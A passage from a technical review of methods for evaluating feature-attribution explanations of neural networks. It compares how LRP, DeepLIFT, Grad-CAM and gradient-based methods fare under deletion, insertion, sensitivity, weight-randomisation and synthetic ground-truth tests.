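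|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 4.5 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 12.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 8.4 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 7.0 | 6.6 | 11.9 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Gradient times input | 10.7 | 12.9 | 5.3 | 12.2 | 12.3 | 5.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 7.8 |

On DeiT, a vision transformer, LRP and gradient times input swap places. LRP falls to 10th or worse, and gradient times input rises to between 5th and 6th.

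This may explain part of the disagreement, because Klein and colleagues combined the scores from all three networks before ranking the methods. They also report that LRP's rankings differ between convolutional networks and transformers. On convolutional networks they used the gamma and epsilon rules, but on transformers they had to use a rule that keeps only positive terms, which they say biases the relevance scores. Feature size could also matter. Guo and colleagues divided each image into 196 patches and gave each patch one attribution, which may help a method whose pixel values are scattered. Neither study isolates these causes, so one could cite a benchmark to argue either that LRP is unfaithful on images or that it is among the most faithful methods.

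Average ranks also hide how weak some of the scores are, because methods are ranked even when all of them score near zero. Two of Guo and colleagues' metrics correlate the summed attributions of random sets of patches with the change in output when those patches are removed. (They call one of these "infidelity", although it is a correlation and higher is better.) On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, every method's average correlation on both metrics was between −0.041 and 0.057, so none of the 15 methods could usefully predict the change in output.

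For text, DeepLIFT had the worst average rank of nine methods on an LSTM that classified news articles, and ranked seventh on an LSTM for film reviews. These results fit the earlier warning about LSTMs. But DeepLIFT also did poorly on the text transformers, so the LSTMs' gates cannot fully explain its poor results.

### Deletion and insertion can reverse the order

The appendix of *DeepFaith* makes it possible to compare the two kinds of curve directly. These are the areas for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with ranks among the 15 methods in brackets:

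| Method | Deletion, lower is better | Insertion, higher is better | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.078 (1) | 0.368 (11) | 0.290 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.088 (2) | 0.367 (12) | 0.279 |
| LRP | 0.096 (4) | 0.450 (6) | 0.354 |
| Gradient times input | 0.101 (5) | 0.373 (10) | 0.272 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.232 (13) | 0.526 (3) | 0.294 |

Grad-CAM scores better than DeepLIFT in the deletion column but worse in the insertion column. Across all 15 methods, the rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.6, so methods that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

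One plausible cause is that replacing pixels, besides removing information, adds edges, holes and blank areas that the network has rarely or never seen. Suppose a method's ranking produces patterns of holes that lower the class score by an extra $B$ on average, whichever end of the ranking the tester starts from. The areas under its deletion and insertion curves are then both smaller by $B$, which improves its deletion score and worsens its insertion score by the same amount.

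Subtracting one area from the other cancels this extra damage:

$$\Delta A = (A_{\text{least relevant first}} - B) - (A_{\text{most relevant first}} - B).$$

The large differences in the deletion column mostly disappear after the subtraction. DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and gradient times input are within 0.022 of one another, and LRP is third of the 15. The subtraction cancels the damage exactly only if the damage is the same whether the high-ranked or the low-ranked pixels are removed first. That is unlikely when a method's high-ranked pixels form one compact object and its low-ranked pixels are spread over the background.

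### Choosing a method with the test that judges it

A method tuned on a removal test should do well on that test. DeepFaith, for example, is a neural network that Guo and colleagues trained to produce attributions. Part of its training objective was the correlation between summed attributions and output changes. The other part was to imitate explanations from existing methods, after Guo and colleagues had discarded the explanations that scored poorly on any of ten metrics. They then used the same ten metrics to compare DeepFaith with other explanation methods, and it had the best or joint-best average rank on all 12 tasks.

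The result shows that Guo and colleagues' training worked, which was not guaranteed, since the explainer did badly with the correlation objective alone. It does not show that the attributions would do well on a test that was not used in training. This limitation affects the comparison among the other 14 methods less, because Guo and colleagues did not train them.

The same issue arises in a milder form when researchers use a removal test to choose among existing methods. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) studied which genes transformers use to recognise cell types, after pretraining on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. To pick an explanation method, they ranked the input genes, perturbed them from both ends of the ranking, and computed $\Delta A$ for the score of the predicted cell type.

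| Network | LRP, AttnLRP rule | LRP, AH rule | Integrated Gradients | Gradient times input | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell2Sentence, Pythia-410M | 1.283 | 1.198 | 1.160 | −0.600 | 0.013 |
| Cell2Sentence, Gemma2-2B | 0.945 | 1.085 | 0.068 | −0.121 | 0.005 |
| scGPT Blood | 5.140 | 4.948 | −1.576 | 0.268 | −0.008 |

AH and AttnLRP are two rules for passing relevance through a transformer's attention layers. Reversing a ranking swaps its two curves and so changes the sign of $\Delta A$. Gradient times input would therefore have done better than random on both Cell2Sentence models with its ranking reversed. This is strong evidence that LRP differs from gradient times input on these networks, where activations multiply one another.

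Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used this evaluation to choose LRP and then to choose the combination of LRP rules for each model. The choice of rule hardly matters for scGPT, where the better rule improves the score by 0.192 and LRP leads gradient times input by more than 4.6. On the Pythia model, LRP leads Integrated Gradients by 0.123 with the chosen rule but by only 0.038 with the other, so most of the lead comes from choosing the rule on the same test that measures it. Choosing the rule on one set of cells and reporting the score on another would give a fairer estimate, although it would still favour whichever method suits this way of perturbing genes.

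For a different model, which predicts how cells respond to a change in one gene, they were more careful and computed the ranking on separate cells. LRP again separated relevant from irrelevant genes, with a $\Delta A$ of 0.491. Removing the input that identifies the changed gene reduced the correlation between predicted and observed responses from 0.506 to 0.035. The relevance that LRP had assigned to that input agreed well with the resulting output changes (a rank correlation of 0.814). The two attention rules produced nearly identical rankings here.

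These results do not settle which method to use on other transformers. In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) applied LRP to LaBraM, a transformer pretrained on electrical recordings of brain activity (EEG). They chose LRP partly because of their own validation experiments and partly because of earlier comparisons of attribution methods, but those comparisons used EEG models that were not transformers. They list a broader comparison on EEG transformers as a next step, and the reversal on DeiT is a good reason to do one.

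Their heatmaps also raise a practical problem for ranking tests. Different training runs for the same task often produced the same pattern of relevance over the scalp, but with the signs reversed. Ranking electrodes by signed relevance would remove them in roughly opposite orders in two such runs. Ranking by absolute value gives similar orders, but then the test cannot check the signs.

### What goes in the place of a removed feature

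A network with a fixed number of inputs needs a value for every pixel, so removing a pixel means replacing its value with another. Common choices are black, zero, grey, the average colour, a blurred copy or noise. Each choice tests the network's response to a different change, and the results can differ widely.

In Klein and colleagues' image results, DeepLIFT came second on the deletion curve and 14th on ROAD. Grad-CAM++, a relative of Grad-CAM, came 13th on deletion and fifth on ROAD. ROAD is also a ranking test, but it fills in removed pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours. This hides the outline of the removed area, which the network could otherwise use in its prediction. The two tests differ in other details, so the way pixels are replaced may not explain the whole reversal.

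When the replacement value equals the method's own baseline, the test can miss the same features the method misses. In the photograph of the black camera, a method with a black baseline gives the camera's pixels an attribution of zero. If the tester also removes pixels by painting them black, neither the picture nor the output changes. This result matches the zero attribution exactly, but it doesn't show whether the network used the camera.

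The size of the removed region also affects the result. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes and found that the maps focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. Small squares leave enough of an object visible for the network to recognise it.

If the score drops after a patch is turned grey, the network may have relied on the patch, or it may have reacted to the unnatural grey area. Researchers call the distortion from this reaction missingness bias. It can favour a particular class, for example if a grid of blank squares resembles something the network learned to recognise.

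This bias affects some scores less than others. If replacing $n$ features shifts the output by the same amount whichever $n$ features they are, the correlation in the Sensitivity-n experiments does not change, for the same reason that it does not change when a constant is added to every attribution. The shift also cancels in the difference $\Delta A$. It does not cancel in infidelity, which squares the whole error. None of these scores corrects a bias that depends on where the replaced features are or what shape they form.

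These choices help explain why removal metrics agree so poorly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett et al., 2019) used measures of reliability from psychological testing and found that scores for saliency maps could be unreliable and inconsistent with one another, so a ranking of methods based on them might not be trustworthy.

Klein and colleagues tested whether metrics for the same criterion ranked a method more similarly than random rankings would. On image data, the metrics did so in only about 27% of cases for DeepLIFT, gradient times input, occlusion and Score-CAM, another relative of Grad-CAM. For three other methods, including a version of DeepLIFT that averages over many baselines, they did so in a large majority of cases. The 27% figure also covers metrics for robustness and complexity, not only removal tests. Still, a single removal score for DeepLIFT on images is a poor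 guide to how it would rank on another removal metric.

### Matching the test to the relevance method

DeepLIFT suits a value test best because its attributions are in units of output and it has an explicit baseline. The tester can reset a set of features to that baseline and compare the sum of their attributions with the drop in output. Mean squared error is more informative than correlation because it also detects attributions that are too large or shifted by a constant. DeepLIFT is only designed to get the total right, so errors on smaller sets measure how well it divides that total among the features, not whether the implementation is correct.

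The same test applies to LRP's epsilon rule, with a baseline of zero, if the network has no biases and its nonlinearities output zero at zero. If the network has biases, the summed relevance scores may not match the drops in output even when the scores are calculated correctly.

For the gamma and $\alpha_1\beta_0$ rules, a ranking test is easier to defend, because these rules have no single baseline input to reset features to. A tester using $\alpha_1\beta_0$ should also look at the two ends of the ranking separately. For example, if $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2)$ has a third input feature that it ignores, the rule scores the three features 5, 0 and 0 at $(x_1, x_2) = (2, 1)$. The most-relevant-first curve correctly starts with $x_1$. But $x_2$ and the ignored feature get the same score, even though $x_2$ lowers the output and the ignored feature has no effect. The start of the least-relevant-first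 curve therefore depends on how the software breaks the tie. The output rises from 5 to 6 if $x_2$ is removed first and stays at 5 if the ignored feature is.

Rescaled Grad-CAM heatmaps have no units, so removing parts of the image can test only their ranking of regions. These regions should be about as large as the cells of the original map, because ranking every pixel of the enlarged heatmap would mostly test how the software interpolated between cells. Checking Grad-CAM's values requires removing features at the feature-map layer.

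## Experiments that change the input or the weights and compare explanations

Some tests compare an attribution with a second attribution rather than with the model's output. The tester explains a prediction, changes the input or the weights, and explains it again. The two explanations should be nearly the same after a barely visible change to the input, and very different after random weights replace the trained ones. Neither test takes the gradient as the right answer, so both seem fairer to LRP, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM. But how much the explanation should change depends on the model and on what the method computes, and most of these scores account for neither.

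### Max-sensitivity

Max-sensitivity, for which lower values count as better, is the largest change in the explanation $\phi(x)$ within a radius $r$ of the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\phi, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|.$$

Yeh and colleagues estimated the maximum by trying 50 random inputs that differed from the original by at most 0.1 in any pixel. Random tries can only underestimate the maximum, and an attacker who searches deliberately may find a nearby input whose explanation differs far more.

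They first scaled every explanation to length 1, so the distance between two explanations is 0 if they are identical, 1.41 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. The table gives averages over 50 images, before and after smoothing each method as SmoothGrad does. All the explanations are in units of output. Guided backpropagation is ordinary backpropagation that also drops negative values at each ReLU.

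| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.56, smoothed 0.28 | 1.15, smoothed 1.15 | 1.16, smoothed 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47, smoothed 0.26 | 1.08, smoothed 0.90 | 0.93, smoothed 0.48 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58, smoothed 0.29 | 1.18, smoothed 1.15 | 1.09, smoothed 0.41 |
| Optimised for removing squares | 0.24 | 0.99 | 1.33 |

Smoothing usually lowered infidelity too, but the infidelity of gradient times input stayed at 1.15 on CIFAR-10. Yeh and colleagues therefore overstate the result slightly when they report that smoothing improved both scores for every method and dataset. When they widened the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose.

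In the last row, the attribution that Yeh and colleagues optimised for removing squares had by far the lowest infidelity on ImageNet (0.04, against 0.15 to 0.25 for the others), so it best predicted the effect of removing squares. It also had the highest max-sensitivity, which means it was the least stable. These experiments did not include LRP, DeepLIFT or Grad-CAM.

### Why a lower value is not always better

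One problem with the score is that a constant explanation gets a perfect 0. Another, which Yeh and colleagues acknowledge, is that an explanation of an unstable model may have to be unstable. In their toy function with two features, moving from $(20, 11.9)$ to $(20, 12.1)$ raises the output only from 16 to 16.1, but the exact gradient changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, a distance of 1.41. A steadier explanation would describe the slopes less accurately, though it might describe the function better over a wider area.

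They also prove that if an explanation changes much more than the output does, its infidelity must be high at some nearby input. This is a good reason to distrust erratic explanations, but only if the perturbations in the infidelity score are large enough. With tiny ones, even a large change in the slopes makes little difference to the predicted change in output, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

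The score also changes with the network, even when the formula for the explanation stays the same. When Yeh and colleagues switched to a digit classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, the max-sensitivity of gradient times input fell from 2.32 to 0.21 and that of Integrated Gradients from 2.05 to 0.16.

Those numbers also have a problem of scale. Two explanations of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so the 2.32 must come from explanations that were not scaled to length 1. Elsewhere, the same paper gives 0.56 for gradient times input on an ordinary MNIST network.

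Comparing slopes with contributions is meaningless without a common scale. In the investment model, $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, the slopes never change, so they score a perfect 0. If each investment can vary by one dollar, the contributions change by up to $\sqrt{1.05^2 + 10^2} \approx 10.05$ dollars. Both explanations are correct, and the contributions change because the investments did.

Scaling explanations to length 1 removes most of this difference, but it also removes the total of the attributions, which DeepLIFT is designed to get right. Scaling can also exaggerate changes. If every attribution is close to zero because the model's output barely depends on any input feature, a trivial change can reverse the direction of the scaled explanation.

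Max-sensitivity can still detect a real fault, such as the jump in gradient times input for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ at $x = 10$. With a radius of 0.1, the raw max-sensitivity at that point is about 10 for gradient times input and 0.1 for DeepLIFT. The raw values are informative here because scaling any single positive attribution to length 1 gives 1, which hides differences in size.

### Separating the method's instability from the network's

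Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that tests of this kind penalize attribution methods for the network's weaknesses. If the prediction changes, the explanation should change too. When they added uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to an image, their classifier got about half of the noisy copies wrong, and with noise of up to 0.06, it got 85% wrong.

Kiourti and colleagues' alternative, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations of inputs near the original that have the same predicted class and a class score within $\delta$ of the original score. To find these inputs, they train a generative adversarial network for each image, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from the original.

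Kiourti and colleagues compared a well-trained and a badly trained classifier on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. Under an older sensitivity score, which compares an input with nearby training examples, Integrated Gradients was the least robust method on the good CIFAR-10 network but the fourth most robust on the bad one. The order of the methods under OSR was the same on both networks. They take this as evidence that OSR measures the methods and not the network.

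The problem they identify is real, but ranking the methods in the same order on every network is weak evidence that they have solved it. A score that depended only on the usual size of each method's attributions would do the same. The definition of OSR includes no rescaling, and a constant explanation still gets a perfect score.

"Similar output" also allows large differences. In their example images, $\delta$ is 5, and a fall of 5 in the predicted class's score divides the odds of that class by about 148 if the other class scores stay the same. Even equal outputs can have different causes. The function $x_1 + x_2$ is 1 at both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, but a different feature contributes the 1 in each case. Limiting the distance between inputs makes such cases less extreme but doesn't rule them out.

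SmoothGrad came second for robustness and last on a removal test, so Kiourti and colleagues ask whether there is a trade-off between the two. A simpler reason may be that the removal test adds up attributions as if they were contributions, while SmoothGrad gives slopes. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which did better on the removal test, already give contributions.

### Sensitivity Consistency

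*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) includes the model's output in the comparison again. Under its criterion, an explanation should change most when one alters the features that matter most to the prediction, so an explanation is not rewarded merely for being stable.

Tan divides an image into segments of about 50 pixels and blanks out random combinations of them with 5,000 masks per image. For each mask, Tan records the change in the network's confidence and the rank correlation between the old and new explanations. Tan then sums the masks twice, weighting them by the change in confidence to map which segments affect the prediction, and by the rank correlation to map which segments affect the explanation. The Sensitivity Consistency score is the rank correlation between the two maps.

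In the linear model $3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, the contributions are 3, 2 and 1. Setting $x_1$ to zero changes them to 0, 2 and 1, which have a rank correlation of −0.5 with the original contributions. The correlation is 0.5 when $x_2$ is set to zero and 1 when $x_3$ is. The contributions' ranking therefore changes most when the most important feature is set to zero, as the metric requires. The gradient is exactly right, but it is $(3, 2, 1)$ in every case, so the amount it changes does not show which feature matters most.

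A fixed ranking might even get a positive score, because Tan's procedure uses the same random masks for both maps, and both maps partly reflect how often those masks happened to keep each segment.

On MNIST, most methods scored above 0.6, including LRP at 0.609. On CIFAR-10, LRP fell to −0.012 and Grad-CAM scored 0.052, about the same as random explanations, while DeepLIFT scored highest at 0.351. The MNIST test used a four-layer network and the CIFAR-10 test used ResNet-18, so the results do not show whether the change of images or of network caused LRP's lower score. Grad-CAM may have scored low because 32×32-pixel images leave few locations in a late layer.

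Tan then tested a vision transformer on ImageNet, leaving out LRP, and the ranking of the methods changed. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients now did best, and DeepLIFT did poorly. Twenty-one participants rated how well each explanation showed the basis of the prediction, and their ratings followed roughly the same pattern. But the participants could not check what the network had used, so their ratings measure how convincing the explanations were, not whether they were correct.

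A second version of the metric blanks out groups of weights instead of image segments. Its scores were much lower. Integrated Gradients scored highest on MNIST, at 0.32. On CIFAR-10, LRP was again no better than random.

### Replacing the trained weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a harsher test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The tester replaces the trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time from last to first, and recomputes the explanation after each replacement. The network's output soon becomes meaningless, so an explanation that hardly changes cannot have been explaining the trained network's output.

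Testers often measure the change with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A low value is therefore good in this test. Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation failed.

Whether a method passes can depend on whether the tester keeps the signs of the attributions. Yeh and colleagues randomised only the final layer of a ResNet-50 and measured the rank correlation between old and new explanations. For the gradient and Integrated Gradients, with and without smoothing, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.18 with signs and between 0.57 and 0.62 with absolute values. When a feature switches from evidence for the class to evidence against it, the absolute value of its attribution can stay the same.

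Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran the test on methods that modify backpropagation, using 200 images per network. DeepLIFT passed, while deep Taylor decomposition and several methods related to guided backpropagation failed. The result for LRP depended on the rule. LRP failed with the $\alpha_1\beta_0$ rule but passed with LRP-0, which Sixt et al. count as a gradient method because it equals gradient times input on ReLU networks.

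They also kept the trained weights and explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. For the methods that had failed, the maps for the two classes had an SSIM very close to 1. For the other methods, it was between 0.4 and 0.8. In one photograph, the $\alpha_1\beta_0$ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. With both maps scaled to run from 0 to 1, the absolute differences over the whole picture added up to 0.000371.

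### How a backward pass loses information

With the $\alpha_1\beta_0$ rule, passing relevance down one layer means multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries. Consider a network with two units per layer, and suppose the matrix is the same at every layer:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The explanation for "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first unit of the last layer, and the explanation for "dog" starts with all of it on the second. These starting vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. Vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1.

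| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

Each multiplication triples what the two units have in common and leaves the difference between them at 1. After three layers, the explanations are nearly the same.

This happens even when relevance is conserved. Dividing the matrix by 3 makes each unit's shares add up to 1, as LRP's conservation principle requires, and does not change the cosine similarities. The total relevance then stays at 1 in every layer, but the difference between the units shrinks to 1/27.

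In a real network the matrices differ from layer to layer, but Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of nonnegative matrices still approaches a matrix of rank one, which maps every vector onto the same line. In that limit, the later layers can change only the heatmap's overall size or sign.

Negative entries allow a method to escape but do not guarantee it. For example, the matrix

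$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

keeps perpendicular vectors perpendicular however many times one applies it. But LRP with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, which includes negative terms, still lost the information from later layers in the experiments.

Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence to measure the loss directly. They replace the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, pass both back through the trained network and track the cosine similarity between them. For all the methods except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, the similarity converged to at least 0.99 on some network, though LRP with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$ converged less strongly on VGG-16. Even on a six-layer network, the median similarity for LRP with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ was above 0.999999.

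Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation on DeepLIFT, whose backward pass tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other through negative weights. When they removed this interaction, the modified DeepLIFT converged as their theory predicted.

Combining LRP rules helps only partly. Using LRP-0 in the dense layers and a rule such as $\alpha_1\beta_0$ in the convolutional layers made VGG-16's heatmaps respond to randomisation, but the dense layers mostly made regions brighter or dimmer and could not change which details stood out within them. The combination did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer.

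Grad-CAM avoids this kind of loss because it uses the ordinary gradient through the layers above its feature maps. This does not show that its map is correct at the level of pixels.

### The case against ranking methods by randomisation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) start *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* from a conflict between two kinds of test. On ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did worse than gradient methods under top-down randomisation. But when Binder and colleagues replaced the regions each method ranked most relevant with 15-pixel-wide patches from a blurred copy of the image, the class score fell substantially more for guided backpropagation and those LRP variants than for the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

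They blame the randomisation test, for two main reasons. The first is that noise can lower the similarity between explanations. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM compares the patches at each location:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_A\mu_B + C_1}{\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ a variance and $\sigma_{AB}$ the covariance between the patches, while $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. Suppose both means are equal, both variances are 0.04, the covariance is 0.02 and $C_2$ is 0.0009. SSIM is then 0.51. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.04 to each map leaves the covariance unchanged but doubles the variances, and SSIM falls to 0.25. The test would count this as an improvement, although all we did was add noise. Two completely unrelated maps with the original variances would do best of all, at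 0.01.

This matters because gradients of deep ReLU networks often look like noise. Binder and colleagues treat that as a weakness of the explanation. It is a weakness if the user wants to know what contributed to the score, but if the user wants to know how small changes to the input affect the score, a rough gradient may be an exact description of a rough function. Either way, a lower SSIM after randomisation does not show that the original explanation was better.

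Their second reason is that random weights leave part of the model unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a feature, no choice of weights above them can make the feature matter. Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16's trained layers up to layer 12, randomised the rest five times, and recomputed LRP explanations. Areas such as a lake surface and a lawn were irrelevant before and after randomisation, so a faithful explanation should not change there.

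Skip connections, which carry activations past a block of layers, preserve even more. After Binder and colleagues randomised the weights of a late convolution in a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores still correlated with the original scores. The LRP explanation barely changed, because most of the relevance passed through the skip connection. A completely different heatmap would be wrong in such a case, so a test should not require one.

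Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues consider one neuron with random weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Its inputs are a strong group of activations and a weak group, with every strong activation at least $K$ times as large as every weak one. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's contribution is at least as large is no more than

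$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\left(K \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{strong}}}{n_{\text{weak}}}}\right),$$

where $n_{\text{strong}}$ and $n_{\text{weak}}$ are the sizes of the groups. With $K = 10$ and groups of equal size, this is 3.2%. If the weak group is 100 times as large, it is 25%. So a heatmap dominated by strongly activated regions can stay similar for a legitimate reason, although the result covers only one neuron and the effect weakens when there are many small activations.

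Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the test, that changing the weights should change the explanation when it changes the model's behaviour. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect on an explanation, not to rank methods by the size of the effect. They also suggest excluding both the features that the lower layers do not respond to and the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. These corrections would have to be worked out separately for each architecture.

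### Measuring stability and target sensitivity together

Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, address both concerns in one calculation. They call an explanation stable if it is free of variation that is irrelevant to the prediction, and target-sensitive if it differs for different outputs. Montavon and his co-author Müller also contributed to Binder and colleagues' reply, and here they treat the loss of information found by Sixt and colleagues as a real danger.

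They explain every output of the network for one input and put the results in a matrix, with one column per output. They then divide each column by its sum so that it adds up to 1. The singular values of this matrix, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, measure how strongly it stretches or shrinks vectors along perpendicular directions. A large $\sigma_1$ means the explanation can contain large values that mostly cancel out, which is typical of noisy heatmaps. If all the singular values except $\sigma_1$ are zero, every output gets the same heatmap apart from its scale.

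The combined score is

$$\mathrm{SSM} = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}}{\sigma_1}.$$

With two outputs, this ranges from 1 to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$. In the example with the matrix $A$, dividing by 3 at each layer gives singular values of 1 and 1/27 after three layers, so the score is 1.0007, almost the worst possible. The opposite fault gets a poor score too. Take the matrix

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

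After three layers the relevance for "cat" is $(4.5, -3.5)$ and for "dog" $(-3.5, 4.5)$. The two explanations are clearly different and each still sums to 1, but their values have grown large and mostly cancel. The singular values are 8 and 1, and the score is 1.008.

LRP's gamma rule moves between these extremes. For each layer, let $c$ be the largest ratio of negative to positive contributions at any unit. Maeß and colleagues show that one layer can multiply the sum of the absolute relevances by at most

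$$1 + \frac{2c}{1 - c + \gamma}.$$

For $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2)$ at $(2, 1)$, the terms are 6 and −1, so $c = 1/6$. The factor is 1.4 for $\gamma = 0$ and 1.18 for $\gamma = 1$. Over ten layers with the same ratio, the bounds are about 29 and 5.3. A larger $\gamma$ therefore limits noise but brings the rule closer to $\alpha_1\beta_0$, under which the differences between classes disappear. Maeß and colleagues expect an intermediate $\gamma$ to work best, and they report that deletion curves on MNIST and ImageNet partly capture this trade-off.

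This is a good account of what can go wrong, but the score does not measure whether the explanation matches the model. Suppose a method put all of each class's relevance on one arbitrary pixel, a different one for each class. All the singular values would be 1 and the score would be perfect, whatever the network had used. Target sensitivity can also be too high. If a network uses many of the same features to recognize two breeds of dog, the correct explanations for those breeds should be similar.

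### What remains of each side's case

Binder and colleagues are right that one should not rank explanation methods by how much their maps change after top-down randomisation. Noise improves the scores, and a correct map should keep some similarity to the original. A better test would measure whether the explanation changed in proportion to the part of the output it is meant to explain.

But their reply does not justify using the $\alpha_1\beta_0$ rule throughout a deep network. Sixt and colleagues found nearly identical maps for different classes without randomising any weights, and gave a mathematical reason. Features that the lower layers ignore should have no relevance for either class, but that does not explain why the remaining features get almost the same shares for a cat and a dog. The objection applies much less to LRP-0, and how far it applies to the gamma rule depends on $\gamma$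 and the depth of the network.

Explanations can fail in this way and still do well under occlusion because most photographs in these datasets show one main object. If a heatmap marks that object without distinguishing between classes, blurring the marked region will often still lower the class score. To test whether an explanation is specific to the class, one could use photographs that show both a cat and a dog, explain each score separately, and blur the most relevant region for each. Blurring the region from a correct "cat" explanation should lower the "cat" score more than blurring the region from the "dog" explanation does, and the reverse should hold for the "dog" score.

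## Experiments in which the correct explanation is known

None of the tests so far had a correct explanation to compare with. Researchers can get one by inventing a problem. They write down the rule that produces the output, train a network on examples of it, and score each explanation against the rule. They then no longer need the gradient as a stand-in for the correct explanation. But they still have to decide what it means for a feature to matter, and if they use one method's definition, the scores will favour that method.

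The key can also describe how the data were generated rather than how the model works. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) make this distinction in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. Suppose a researcher generates house prices from floor area alone, but the data also include the number of rooms, which rises with floor area. A network might predict the prices well from the number of rooms. An explanation that credits the number of rooms would then be right about the network but wrong according to a key based on how the prices were generated.

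### The Lorenz-63 study

Lorenz-63 is a simplified model of convection that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. Its state consists of three numbers that change according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \quad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \quad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3} z.$$

The state circles around two lobes, and near the centre a tiny change can decide which lobe it enters next.

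Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, a manuscript submitted to a journal, trained a network to predict this system's state 0.25 time units ahead from its current state. The network has three hidden ReLU layers and explains 99.99% of the variance in unseen data.

Because the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could also calculate how a tiny change in the initial state would alter the true forecast. From these physical derivatives they built three references:

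- the derivative itself;
- the derivative multiplied by the value of the input;
- the derivative averaged along a straight line from a baseline and multiplied by the distance from that baseline.

These are the formulas for the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, with the physical derivative in place of the network's.

The equation for $z$ alone shows how much the references differ. At $x = 6$, $y = 4$ and $z = 3$, the rate of change is $24 - 8 = 16$. The table lists the three references for this rate, using a baseline of zero, and the methods that grouped with each in the study.

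| Reference | Values for $x$, $y$ and $z$ | Methods in the same group |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 4, 6, −2.67 | Plain gradient |
| Derivative times state | 24, 24, −8 | Gradient times input, three LRP rules |
| Derivative integrated from the baseline | 12, 12, −8 | Integrated Gradients, exact Shapley values |

Only the values in the last row add up to 16.

Higgs and colleagues found the groups by correlating the seven methods and three references with one another over 500 states. The signed values of the plain gradient's group were almost uncorrelated with those of gradient times input's group (between −0.08 and 0.02). They then scored each method against each reference. Magnitude correlation, which ignores signs, measures whether the large values are in the right places.

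| Score | Matched reference | Mismatched reference |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude correlation | 0.86 to 0.99, leaving out $\alpha_1\beta_0$ | 0.19 to 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.65 to 0.76 |

This comparison is the best direct evidence that one reference cannot work for all methods. Both columns use the same network, states and explanations, and differ only in the reference used to score the explanations.

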